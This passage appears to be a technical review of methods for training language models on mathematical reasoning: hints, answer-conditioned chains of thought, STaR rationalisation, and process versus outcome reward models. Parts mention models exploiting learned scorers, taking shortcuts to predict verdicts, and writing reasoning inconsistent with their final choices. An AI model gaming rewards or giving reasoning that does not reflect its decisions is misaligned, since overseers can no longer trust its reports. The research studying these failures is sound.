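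The effect depended on what the critique repeated. The teacher gave the student's wording a low probability even when the critique marked the step correct, if it didn't copy the step, but gave a wrong step a high probability when the critique copied it and then explained the mistake. Kara and Ersoy suggest that the teacher tends to repeat text it has already seen. If so, the wording of a critique can matter more than its verdict, and a critique that is clear to a human reader may teach the model the mistake it identifies.

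The critiques had advantages besides alignment. A much stronger model wrote a new critique for every attempt, while the reference solution stayed the same. A fairer test of alignment would have the stronger model write a new solution for each attempt without following the student's steps.

### Restricting the teacher to what the student might write

*Steer, Don't Tell* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback on the student's own error with an attempt to keep the answer from the teacher. Its method, Self-Steered Reasoner, is for problems that a model still can't solve once reinforcement learning has stopped improving it. At this stage, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed all 64 attempts at each of 197 training problems. The method uses privileged information to produce correct solutions to such problems, then trains the model on those solutions.

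The model first summarises one of its failed attempts and compares it with the reference solution. It then writes a diagnosis that identifies the error and proposes a direction, under instructions not to reveal the final answer. A second prompt tells the model to remove any specific values that weren't in the failed attempt and that the student could work out. The software also discards any diagnosis that contains the exact answer.

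Next, the method looks for a good place to intervene. It compares the model's predictions with and without the diagnosis throughout the failed attempt, and picks one of the ten positions where they differ most. It keeps the text up to that position and writes a new continuation. The informed model chooses each token, but only from those to which the uninformed student gives a probability above 2%:

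r(v) = q(v) / Σᵤ q(u), where v and u are tokens with p(·) > 0.02

Here q is the probability with the diagnosis and p the probability without it. Suppose the informed model gives "Hint" a 50% probability of being the next word, "Divide" 40% and "Expand" 10%, while the student gives them 0.5%, 38% and 60%. "Hint" falls below the threshold, so the method chooses "Divide" 80% of the time and "Expand" 20%. The diagnosis still changes the student's preferred approach, but it can't introduce a word that the student would almost never write there.

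Wu and colleagues tested this restriction by generating 16 continuations per problem with it and 16 without it. Both sets used the same failed attempts, diagnoses and intervention points.

| | Without restriction | With restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations with a correct answer | 68.6% | 5.7% |
| Problems solved at least once | 92.9% | 32.0% |
| "Leakage" matches per continuation | 25.44 | 0.02 |

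The leakage figure counts twelve stock phrases, such as "the hint says" and "reference answer", so it measures how often the model mentions the help it was given, not how often it reveals the answer. Both columns used diagnoses that had passed the same screening, so the fall from 25.44 to 0.02 shows that screening the diagnosis doesn't stop the model from writing about it, but restricting the tokens does. A student trained on the unrestricted text could learn to refer to hints that don't exist.

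A second measure captures less visible dependence by estimating how much easier it becomes for the model to recite the reference solution after reading the continuation. This fell from 10.94% to 4.25%, partly because fewer restricted continuations were correct, and correct solutions have more in common with the reference. On the 60 problems that both versions solved, it fell from 8.41% to 5.58%. The restriction seems to have made the solutions less dependent on the reference, though by less than the overall figures suggest.

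The large drop in success follows from the same restriction. A separate test with different thresholds shows the trade-off. The model attempted each problem once, starting from the beginning, and its privileged information was the reference solution without the final answer.

| Minimum student probability | Problems solved out of 197 | Stock phrases per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 0.04 |
| 2% | 31 | 0.16 |
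| 1% | 46 | 0.33 |
| 0.1% | 119 | 2.02 |

To make up for the low success rate, the model diagnoses the new error whenever a continuation fails and tries again, for up to four rounds. With at most 64 continuations per problem, this solved 147 of the 197 problems (74.6%), while correcting 64 original failures once each solved only 102. In the first round, the diagnosis helped the model solve 60 problems, compared with 27 for a solution with its answer removed, which again supports giving feedback on the student's own attempt.

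The model then trained on the recovered solutions, with only the original problem in its prompt, and went back to ordinary reinforcement learning. Its average accuracy on AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT competition reached 66.8%, compared with 61.9% for a model that had continued with RLVR. In the same comparison, a 4-billion-parameter model gained 5.2 points. Ordinary on-policy self-distillation reached 64.1% with the larger model, but its accuracy then declined quickly. These figures come from each method's best checkpoint.

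The restriction may not explain the whole gain, because none of the competing models trained on unrestricted continuations from the same diagnoses. But training on correct solutions was clearly not enough when the model could produce them easily. When Wu and colleagues put the reference solution in the prompt, the model correctly solved all 197 problems, 50 more than their own method had solved, but training on those solutions left it only 0.1 points ahead of continued RLVR.

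## Fine-tuning on reasoning written with the answer in view

Developers also use revealed answers to produce training data. They show a model the answer, ask it for reasoning that reaches the answer, and fine-tune a model on that reasoning without the answer in the prompt. This barely helped Wu and colleagues' larger model, and their 4-billion-parameter model scored 4.5 points lower with it than with continued RLVR.

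### Why developers started showing the answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced the practice in *STaR*, using GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. In their basic method, the model writes reasoning for each training problem, and they fine-tune the original model on the reasoning that ends in the correct answer. They then repeat the process with the improved model. Progress eventually stops because, as in GRPO, problems the model can't solve contribute nothing to training.

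The remedy, called rationalisation, is to mark the correct answer in the prompt whenever the model has failed. For example, when the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, the prompt labels "grocery cart" as correct, and the model writes an explanation that ends in that answer. The software removes the label before training, so the example looks as if the model had found the answer unaided.

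Rationalisation raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, and the higher score took ten more rounds of training. The clearest benefit was faster learning of addition, with accuracy on two-digit sums rising from below 1% to 32% after one round. Zelikman and colleagues left open when and why the method helps. They also found explanations that reached the right answer without supporting it, for example by asserting that the chosen option had the property in the question.

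*RAVR* (2025) gives a formal argument for showing the answer. Let p(z) be the probability that a model writes reasoning z, and s(z) the probability that z leads to the correct answer. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on the answer changes the probability of z to

p(z | answer) = p(z) · s(z) / μ

where μ is the model's overall success rate. Reasoning that succeeds more often than average therefore becomes more likely. Suppose a model takes a sound approach 5% of the time and succeeds with it 90% of the time, while its other attempts succeed 10% of the time. Its overall success rate is 14%, and conditioning on the answer raises the share of sound attempts from 5% to 32%.

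But a developer can get the same 32% by hiding the answer and keeping only the attempts that succeed. If a model with the answer in its prompt followed Bayes' rule, it would produce the same mix of reasoning for each problem as this filtering does, with less computation. Any difference in what students learn from the two kinds of reasoning must therefore come from the model using the answer in some other way.

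### The same problems with and without the answer

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They gave Qwen3-8B the same mathematics problems with two prompts. The answer-blind prompt contained only the problem, while the answer-conditioned prompt also contained the answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept 935 problems for which both prompts produced a chain of thought with the correct answer. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set of chains, with the same settings, and tested both copies without showing them any answers.

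| Test | Answer-blind chains | Answer-conditioned chains |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school) | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition) | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Minerva (graduate science and engineering) | 48.7 | 38.5 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (harder competition) | 71.7 | 44.4 |

These scores are averages over three training runs. The untrained model scored 95.2 on MATH-500, so training on its own unaided reasoning made no difference, while training on answer-conditioned reasoning made the model worse. The drop was greater on harder problems. The two students did equally well on the easiest level of MATH-500 but were 20 points apart on the two hardest levels. AIME has only 60 problems over the two years, but the drop was similar in every run, at 26.7 to 28.3 points.

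Developers usually check such data by keeping only the chains that end in the correct answer. Every chain in both sets passes this check, so it can't detect the damage. The same happened with programming problems, where Lee and colleagues kept only solutions that passed all the tests. The student's pass rate on MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, was 68.3% after answer-blind training and 58.8% after answer-conditioned training. The gap varied from 5.3 to 11.9 points between runs.

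The answer-conditioned chains in mathematics were about 5,800 characters shorter than the answer-blind ones, which could have explained the result. To test this, the researchers cut each answer-blind chain to the length of its counterpart while keeping the correct answer. A student trained on the shortened chains scored 95.0 on MATH-500, so length wasn't the cause.

On multiple-choice tests, the answer-conditioned student showed no clear penalty. It scored 54.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 40.2% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 54.8% and 37.6% for the answer-blind student. Lee and colleagues suggest that such questions require little derivation, but this is doubtful for GPQA's difficult science questions. Their untrained model scored only 41.9% on GPQA, whereas *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues,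 2026) reports 58.1% for untrained Qwen3-8B. Lee and colleagues' test may have led the models to reason less, which could hide a loss.

### Announcing the answer before deriving it

The correct answer appeared in the first fifth of Qwen3-8B's reasoning in 47.4% of chains written with the answer in view, compared with 26.6% of chains written without it.

To find out whether these early statements mattered, Lee and colleagues divided the answer-conditioned chains into two groups and trained a student on each. In one training run, the student trained on the 438 chains with an early answer scored 64.2% on MATH-500, while the student trained on the other 497 scored 86.2%. Answer-blind chains for the same two groups of problems led to scores of 94.0% and 94.8%, so the choice of problems can't explain the gap. Over three runs, students trained on chains with an early answer scored an average of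 16.9 points lower than those trained on the others, after adjustment for the difference between the problems. Discarding the early-answer chains therefore recovers some of the lost accuracy, but not all of it.

The researchers then took the 438 chains and deleted only the line in which the answer first appeared, typically 1.4% of the text. Training on the edited chains raised the score from 64.2% to 88.8%. The model had also written the rest with the answer in view, so most of the harm seems to come from teaching the student to state an answer before working it out. A student trained on solutions to 3(x − 4) = 18 that begin "the answer should be 10" may learn to state a number first and then justify it, which at test time means stating a number it hasn't worked out.

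The resulting student did worse than the answer-blind student in two ways. It was 9.5 points less accurate on problems that both answered, a gap Lee and colleagues call a derivation deficit. It also gave no usable answer to 7.4% of the problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student. Although it had trained on shorter chains, it wrote longer ones in the test, averaging about 17,900 characters compared with 13,900. Lee and colleagues argue that it kept writing without reaching a conclusion because it had never learned to derive an unknown answer. But the original model could solve these problems, so it would be more accurate to say that training had weakened this ability.

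The student's own final answer also appeared in the first fifth of its reasoning more often (48.7% of cases, compared with 36.5%). Part of this gap arises because a fifth of a longer chain is more text. When the researchers instead looked at a fixed number of characters, on problems that all the students had solved, the gap was 2.3 to 4.4 percentage points.

### What the prompt asks the model to do with the answer

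The answer-conditioned prompt reveals the answer and instructs the model to reason towards it. To separate the two, Lee and colleagues kept the answer visible and changed the instruction. The table gives MATH-500 scores and the drop relative to answer-blind training. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Use of the answer | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reason towards it | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Derive the solution first, then state it | 90.7 | 4.3 |
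| Use it only as a final check | 93.7 | 1.3 |
| Receive it "out of band", apart from the task | 94.3 | 0.7 |

Most of the harm came from how the model used the answer. Telling it to derive the solution first removed nearly three quarters of the loss, and the last two instructions removed almost all of it. The losses under those two instructions may be slightly understated, because their students were trained with a different memory-saving technique. An answer-blind student trained with that technique scored 96.2 in its only run, and measured against that score the losses would be 2.5 and 1.9 points. The overall pattern resembles that of bottom-out hints, since human students seem to learn more from those hints when they think about them.

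However, the model could already solve all 935 problems without seeing the answer, so when told to use the answer only as a check, it can solve them as usual. The same instruction might not help at all on problems the model can't solve, which are the ones for which STaR reveals the answer. The comparison of instructions therefore doesn't show that a developer can avoid the harm and still get useful data from failed problems.

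Lee and colleagues tested STaR's approach by adding rationalised chains for failed problems to a set of answer-blind chains. Qwen3-8B scored 91.2 with the additional chains and 95.2 without them. The weaker DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 90.7 with them and 92.2 without. In both cases, covering more problems didn't make up for the damage from the added chains. The DeepSeek model had started at 79.6, so a developer who compared only its scores before and after training would see an 11-point gain and might wrongly credit the rationalised chains.

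### Predicting the loss before training

Without training anything, a developer can measure how much more often a model states the answer early when the prompt reveals it. For Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 26.6% to 47.4%, an increase of 20.8 percentage points. Across eight models, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.99) between this increase and the points later lost on MATH-500. Qwen3-1.7B's rate rose by 26.2 points, and the model lost 29.8 points on MATH-500. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed no increase and lost only 1.2 points, although even answer-blind training had left it 12 points below its original score.

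For four of the models, the researchers predicted the loss before testing the trained students, and the predictions were off by 0.2 to 5.4 points. This is good evidence for such a small sample, but the predictor may not work for models with a much larger increase. The researchers excluded Phi-4-reasoning, which had an increase of 45.5 points, because both of its students scored below 5% for reasons that had little to do with the answer.

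The loss also appears when one model writes the chains and another learns from them. Answer-conditioned chains from Llama-Nemotron-8B lowered a Qwen3-8B student's score by 14.8 points, and those from GLM-Z1-9B lowered it by 10.2. Chains from Qwen3-8B lowered the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's score by an average of 6.9 points, but this result is unreliable because the losses in the three runs were 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0.

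### A partial replication with chat data

In a related experiment, Peng and colleagues had a large Qwen3 model write reasoning for 100,000 chat questions while it could see a finished response to each, then trained smaller models on the result. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 70.0% to 33.3% for Qwen3-8B, and from 73.3% to 56.7% for a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. But none of the smaller models in this comparison trained on reasoning written without seeing the response. The chat data also contained little competition mathematics, so some of the decline may have come from training on other subjects.

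A smaller experiment does compare against ordinary reasoning. On ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, students scored 45.2 after training on ordinary reasoning and 44.0 after training on reasoning written with the response in view. With a different teacher, the scores were 37.8 and 35.4. These drops are much smaller than those in mathematics, perhaps because an open-ended request has no single answer for the reasoning to reveal.

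One result seems to conflict with the benefit of deriving first. Peng and colleagues told the writer not to reveal the answer until the end, but this didn't reliably help. On AIME 2025, the smaller student's score rose from 33.3% to 35.0%, while the larger one's fell from 56.7% to 52.5%. The writer's word choice also depended slightly more on the response, measured by how much seeing the response reduced uncertainty about the next token. Peng and colleagues compare this to telling people not to think of a white bear, which makes them think of it more.

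However, Lee and colleagues asked for a new derivation, while Peng and colleagues mainly asked the writer to conceal the answer. A chat response is also long enough to guide the reasoning at every point, unlike a single number. Peng and colleagues got better results when the writer first outlined abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", and then followed them. This raised the smaller student's AIME score to 40.0% but left the larger student's unchanged at 56.7%.

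### Where answer-conditioned reasoning has helped

In *HEAL*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used answers only for problems that the teacher, Qwen3-32B, usually failed. If fewer than half of its 30 attempts at a problem were correct, the teacher tried again with the answer in its prompt. If at most one was correct, they also took ten failed attempts, found the largest rise in the teacher's uncertainty during the first third of each, and had the teacher continue from just before that point with a hint.

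Zhang and colleagues also added a filter for sudden jumps to the answer. For each step, it computes

R = perplexity of the step / (remaining uncertainty about the answer + 0.01)

Perplexity measures how surprising the step is to the teacher, and uncertainty is the negative log-probability of the correct answer after the step. An ordinary step with a perplexity of 1.5 that leaves an uncertainty of 2 has a ratio of about 0.75. A surprising step with a perplexity of 6 that reduces the uncertainty to 0.05 has a ratio of 100. The software ignores the last two steps, where a conclusion is normal, and discards the 20% of chains with the highest peak ratios.

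A Qwen2.5 student with 14 billion parameters reached 54.0% on AIME 2024 with this method. A student trained only on the teacher's unaided successes, with the same number of teacher attempts, reached 34.2%. Training on answer-conditioned chains without the filter gave 42.1%. The test is small, and the method also introduced the harder chains in stages, so the exact contribution of each part is uncertain. Even without the stages, the student reached 43.3%, which suggests the additional chains helped.

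*Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports another benefit on questions that require combining facts from several supplied passages. Qwen3-8B trained only on its own correct reasoning scored 42.6% on MuSiQue, the source of the training questions, and 52.1% on the related 2WikiMultiHopQA. STaR, which adds rationalised chains for failed questions, raised these scores to 51.0% and 61.3%. Scores rose on both sets for all four student models. The prompt already contained the supporting facts, so a model that knew the answer could look for the passages that supported it, which may be easier than reconstructing a long derivation.

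Li and colleagues, who also cite the harm that Lee and colleagues found, reveal the answer only to repair failed attempts. Removing these repairs lowered accuracy only from 58.4% to 57.7% on MuSiQue, but from 68.6% to 62.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

The student's starting level may help to explain why rationalised chains for failed problems helped in these experiments but did harm in Lee and colleagues' test. Their Qwen3-8B model already solved 95% of MATH-500, so training could lower its score far more than raise it. The untrained Qwen2.5 student solved only 19% of AIME 2024, and Qwen3-8B answered only 34% of the MuSiQue questions before training. Among the eight models that Lee and colleagues compared, those with higher initial accuracy also tended to lose more from answer-conditioned training (a correlation of 0.76). Zhang and colleagues' other results support this explanation only in part.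 They trained three students on the same set of chains and compared each with a student that learned only from the teacher's unaided successes, with the same number of teacher attempts. The average gain over five tests was 6.1 and 7.8 points for the students that had started at 8% and 19% on AIME 2024, and 2.8 points for the one that had started at 59%. Since even the strongest student gained, differences in tasks, teachers and filters may also matter.

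## Experiments comparing process rewards with outcome rewards

Process supervision and outcome supervision reveal none of the solution, unlike hints and corrections. Comparing the two can therefore show the effect of judging each step instead of only the result.

Researchers have used step scores to select solutions and to train models. In selection, a finished model writes many solutions and a reward model picks one. In training, the scores change the model that writes the solutions, so only training experiments can show whether a learner has improved.

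### How researchers label steps and train a scorer

For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues asked people to read a model's solution beside a reference solution and mark the first major mistake. A major mistake was a step that stated something incorrect, or one that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Steps before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. In the algebra example, 3x = 22 would count as incorrect even though it follows from the line before. The marking produced 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

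For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, a dataset called PRM800K. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one, so later steps had no label. They could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, since a worked solution might have biased them towards one method. They mostly received solutions that the current scorer had rated highly despite a wrong final answer. In a simulation with machine-made labels, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

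A process reward model is a language model trained to read a problem and a solution and predict the label after each step. To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that the steps were correct. If the three lines of a sound solution get 0.95, 0.98 and 0.97, the solution scores 0.90. If a solution that begins with 3x − 4 = 18 gets 0.10, 0.50 and 0.50, it scores 0.025.

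Human labels are expensive, so developers have automated the labeling. *PRO-Step* (2026) names OmegaPRM and Math-Shepherd as well-known examples. Developers usually have a model write several continuations from each step and check how many reach the correct answer. Suppose seven of eight continuations succeed from the correct step 3x − 12 = 18, and one of eight succeeds from the incorrect step 3x − 4 = 18 because the model notices the mistake. The success rates, 0.875 and 0.125, clearly distinguish the two steps, but a rule that accepts any step with at least one successful continuation would label both as correct. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that automatic labels can be less reliable than labels from people or from language models acting as judges, although filtering by consensus helps.

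*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists results that show how large the gap can be on ProcessBench, a test in which a scorer must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Two scorers were built on the same 7-billion-parameter base model, one trained on PRM800K and the other on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels. On school problems, the first scored 68.2 and the second 62.5. On OmniMath, a set of olympiad problems, they scored 44.3 and 7.7. The training sets differed in more than their labels, but the scorer trained on automatic labels was clearly of little use on hard problems.

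### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and reasoning error, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. People judged the reasoning steps on 200 problems per method.

| Training | Method of choosing among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
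|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then an outcome reward model | outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then a process reward model | process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows show the best-known result. A model trained to imitate human solutions and a model rewarded only for final answers reached similar final-answer error, but the second model made reasoning errors almost twice as often. Uesato and colleagues class imitation as process-based because the model learns from every step. However, the human solutions also reveal the answers, so the two methods differ in what the model was shown as well as in what was judged.

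The last two rows come closer to differing only in how solutions were judged, and their results are almost identical, with a difference of 0.4 percentage points in reasoning error. One reason may be that the two reward models had learned much the same thing. The outcome reward model was trained only to predict whether the final answer would be right, yet its predictions agreed with 85% of the human step labels and only 77% of its own training labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it was easier for the model to recognise a wrong step than to compute the answer. Jia and colleagues prove that step rewards can be recovered from totals in a similar way, under stricter conditions. The process reward model also started from the outcome reward model's parameters, which made the two more alike.

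These figures combine the effects of training and selection, since a reward model also picked the final solution. When each model gave a single answer, which isolates the effect of training, final-answer error was 34.4% after training with the process reward model, 31.2% with the outcome reward model, and 35.0% with a reward for correct answers alone. So step labels didn't make this model more accurate than a learned outcome score did.

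Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested reward models only as a way to select among solutions. A fixed model based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The solution that the process reward model ranked highest had the correct answer 78.2% of the time. Selecting with an outcome reward model or by majority vote was less accurate, and the gap grew with the number of solutions. In its announcement, OpenAI described training a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", but the researchers never trained the model that wrote the solutions on those rewards. They also graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so the 78.2% figure doesn't measure whether the reasoning was sound.

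Lightman and colleagues first compared process and outcome reward models that had learned from different solutions. For a fairer test, they trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, which their large process reward model labelled. Training on its labels for each step worked better than training on its labels for whole solutions. Both worked better than training on final-answer checks, which count a solution as correct even when faulty reasoning happens to reach the right answer. Lightman and colleagues think an earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found no such advantage for step labels because it used too few of them. The data from Lightman and colleagues suggest that a small amount of process supervision does about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

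### Checking the claims in a solution with a program

To avoid relying on a learned scorer, which a model under training may exploit, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, had a program check the steps. They first fine-tuned models to write their reasoning in a fixed format. In chess, for example, the model lists candidate moves and states for each one whether it captures a piece, how the game might continue and how likely the player is to win. The program then compares these claims with the rules and with the analysis of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. The total reward is

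R = R_format + R_answer + λ · Σₖ wₖ · rₖ

where rₖ is the score for one type of claim, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the importance of the reasoning. The weights wₖ add up to 1 and shift during training towards the claims the model still gets wrong.

The comparison isolates the effect of the judging well, because the models trained with and without the process reward had the same fine-tuning. In the table, win-rate error is the average difference between the model's estimates and the engine's. Consistency is how often the model chose the move it had rated highest.

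| Model | Training | Best move found | Win-rate error (points) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | format only | 21.2% | 31.0 | 96.1% |
| | + outcome reward | 53.4% | 45.2 | 72.1% |
| | + outcome and process rewards | 53.6% | 21.8 | 97.8% |
| Llama, 8 billion | format only | 21.5% | 34.6 | 97.8% |
| | + outcome reward | 54.1% | 73.2 | 31.2% |
| | + outcome and process rewards | 54.5% | 28.6 | 98.5% |

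The process reward left accuracy almost unchanged but made the written analysis much more reliable. With the outcome reward alone, the Llama model contradicted its own analysis in more than two thirds of positions. Part of the increase in win-rate error comes from missing estimates, which Kim and colleagues counted as errors of 100 points. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had an average error of 100 after outcome-only training, so it had almost certainly stopped giving usable estimates.

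The same pattern appeared on GSM8K with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Accuracy was 76.0% with the outcome reward alone and 76.3% with both rewards. The share of correct arithmetic claims rose from 65.8% to 90.5%, and the share of final answers that matched the model's own conclusion rose from 62.1% to 88.9%. The arithmetic check evaluates each calculation separately, so a model can score well on it while following the wrong plan. For example, the check would accept 18 + 4 = 22 in the faulty algebra solution.

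The models improved on the measures they were rewarded for, as expected, but two other results are more informative. A version rewarded for consistency but not for arithmetic still got 86.3% of its arithmetic right. Kim and colleagues also altered the win-rate estimates in the chess models' reasoning to see whether the chosen move changed. It changed in 93.6% of positions after training with both rewards, compared with 41.5% after outcome-only training. The move choices of the model trained with both rewards therefore depended much more on its written reasoning.

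### Higher accuracy with less valid reasoning

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) found the opposite pattern in a Qwen2.5 model with only 0.5 billion parameters. They trained it on GSM8K with GRPO and rewarded either the final answer, the share of steps that matched the calculations in the reference solution, or a mixture of the two. The last reference calculation usually produces the final answer, so the process reward also rewarded correct final answers.

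| Reward | Accuracy | Valid reasoning | Difference from reference length (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 40% | 3.64 |
| Process only | 63.73% | 22% | 6.49 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% | 60% | 3.49 |

The process reward alone raised accuracy by 10 percentage points but produced the longest solutions and the fewest valid ones. According to the abstract of *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, process-only training leads to sounder steps and more suitable lengths, but the paper's detailed results contradict this. Rewarding each matching calculation can encourage a model to write many such calculations without a coherent plan. Palandye and colleagues penalised solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference, but this evidently didn't prevent the problem.

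The accuracy figures come from 1,319 test problems, so the choice of problems is unlikely to explain the gap. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and another run might have given a different result. A mixture with only 10% process reward scored 49.30%, below outcome-only training, and this too could be due to variation between runs. The validity figures come from just 45 problems, so 22% and 40% are 10 and 18 solutions. On those problems, the model trained only to match reference steps matched 64% of the steps, while the outcome-trained model matched 77%. A model should do best on the measure it was trained to maximise, so the small sample may not be representative.

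### Step scores only when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* switches between outcome and process rewards rather than choosing one or mixing them. The model trains with ordinary GRPO on the checked answers unless every rollout in a group fails. In that case, the method uses a process reward model, gives each step the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, and compares this sum with the group average.

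Adding the scores of later steps to a step's own score credits it for what it leads to, but can also favour early steps for no good reason. If a solution has three steps that all score 0.5, the sums are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. In a group of such solutions, the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.41, so the steps get advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Training would then encourage the first step and discourage the last, although both scored 0.5.

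The experiments trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems. The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Checked answers, ordinary GRPO | 24.8% |
| Checked answers, a corrected version of GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores on every problem | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores only when every rollout fails | 26.7% |
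| *VeriGate* without the switch | 21.7% |
| *VeriGate* | 27.8% |

Replacing checked answers with step scores greatly reduced performance, but using step scores only for failed groups avoided this. When step scores were used mattered more than how they were combined. The full method beat ordinary GRPO by 3.0 points for this model and by 1.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. *VeriGate* reports these improvements as about 20% and 12%, but those figures are averages of relative gains. For example, the larger model's rise from 6.67% to 10.00% on AIME, which is one more problem out of 30, counts as a 50% gain. The full method's advantage over the corrected version of GRPO, which used no step scores, was only 1.2 points.

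The researchers tested reasoning quality by having a second process reward model score the solutions. *VeriGate*'s solutions scored higher than those of a model trained on the product of step scores. This comparison didn't include ordinary GRPO, so it is no evidence that *VeriGate* makes reasoning sounder than rewarding answers does.

### Learning to judge steps from verdicts on answers

Fan and colleagues asked whether outcome rewards could teach a model to judge steps. Their models read other models' solutions, reasoned about them, labelled every step as valid or invalid, and predicted whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended only on the prediction about the final answer.

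After training on 3,200 solutions to MATH problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons at length before answering improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. A version that reasons less improved from 63.8 to 77.7. When this second model had to give its labels without writing any reasoning beforehand, it started at 47.5 and gained only 0.7 points. Two annotators checked its judgements on 60 solutions. It located the first error correctly in 47, and in 38 of those it also explained the error correctly.

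Fan and colleagues explain the result with an inequality. Let Z be the model's written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D the true verdict on the answer, and R what the model has worked out before it starts to reason. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P) − H(D | Y, R)

The left-hand side is the information that the reasoning contains about the step labels. The right-hand side is the initial uncertainty about the verdict, minus a term for the model's error rate P, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the step labels were known. Suppose half the solutions are correct, the model can't distinguish them from the incorrect ones before reasoning, and its verdicts after reasoning are wrong 10% of the time. If the step labels fully determine the verdict, the reasoning must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits of information about the labels.

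The bound cannot exceed one bit, because the verdict is either right or wrong. Finding which of ten equally likely steps is faulty takes about 3.3 bits. A model could therefore satisfy the inequality by detecting that a solution contains a mistake, without locating it.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at judging answers, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. A related model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved at both. Fan and colleagues conclude that the weaker model found a shortcut for predicting the outcome, and that the method needs a model that already tends to check solutions step by step.

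Better judgement of steps brought little or no improvement in solving problems. The version that reasons at length gained only 0.8 points on AIME 2026 and 1.6 points on the February 2026 HMMT. The version that reasons less stayed at 53.3% on AIME and fell from 36.4% to 31.8% on HMMT. When Fan and colleagues used ordinary RLVR to train the same model to solve problems, its ProcessBench score fell slightly, from 63.8 to 62.8. An outcome reward for judging solutions can thus improve the judgement of steps, which an outcome reward for solving problems did not.

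### Does process supervision generalise better?

The best evidence that process supervision generalises better comes from using reward models to choose among solutions. Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models on 234 questions from calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics exams that appeared after the models' training data was collected. Given 100 solutions per question, the process reward model chose a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. Its lead over the outcome reward model ranged from 4 percentage points in competition mathematics to 18 in calculus. The test covered only technical subjects with answers that are easy to check.

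Models trained with process rewards haven't shown such a clear advantage. Uesato and colleagues trained their models on GSM8K and tested them on pre-algebra problems from MATH. All the models had error rates between 60% and 70%, with no noticeable trend by type of supervision. *VeriGate*'s tests included problems outside its training sets, but more than two thirds of the smaller model's total gain over ordinary GRPO came from one set of competition problems. Palandye and colleagues tested only on GSM8K.

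Kim and colleagues showed that their method works in both chess and arithmetic, but they trained separate models for each and didn't test whether a model that learns to reason soundly about chess also does so in mathematics. When they changed the chess prompt to allow free-form reasoning, accuracy fell by 4.8 points for the model trained with both rewards and by 4.1 points for the model trained only with outcome rewards, although they describe the process-trained model as more robust.

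These results differ partly because a scorer used for selection only has to rank solutions that a fixed model has already written. During training, its scores change what the model writes, so it also has to remain accurate on solutions unlike those it learned from. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that process reward models of the time typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. Fan and colleagues' newer judges do much better. After training on MATH solutions, the stronger one scored 80.0 on OmniMath, up from 59.4.

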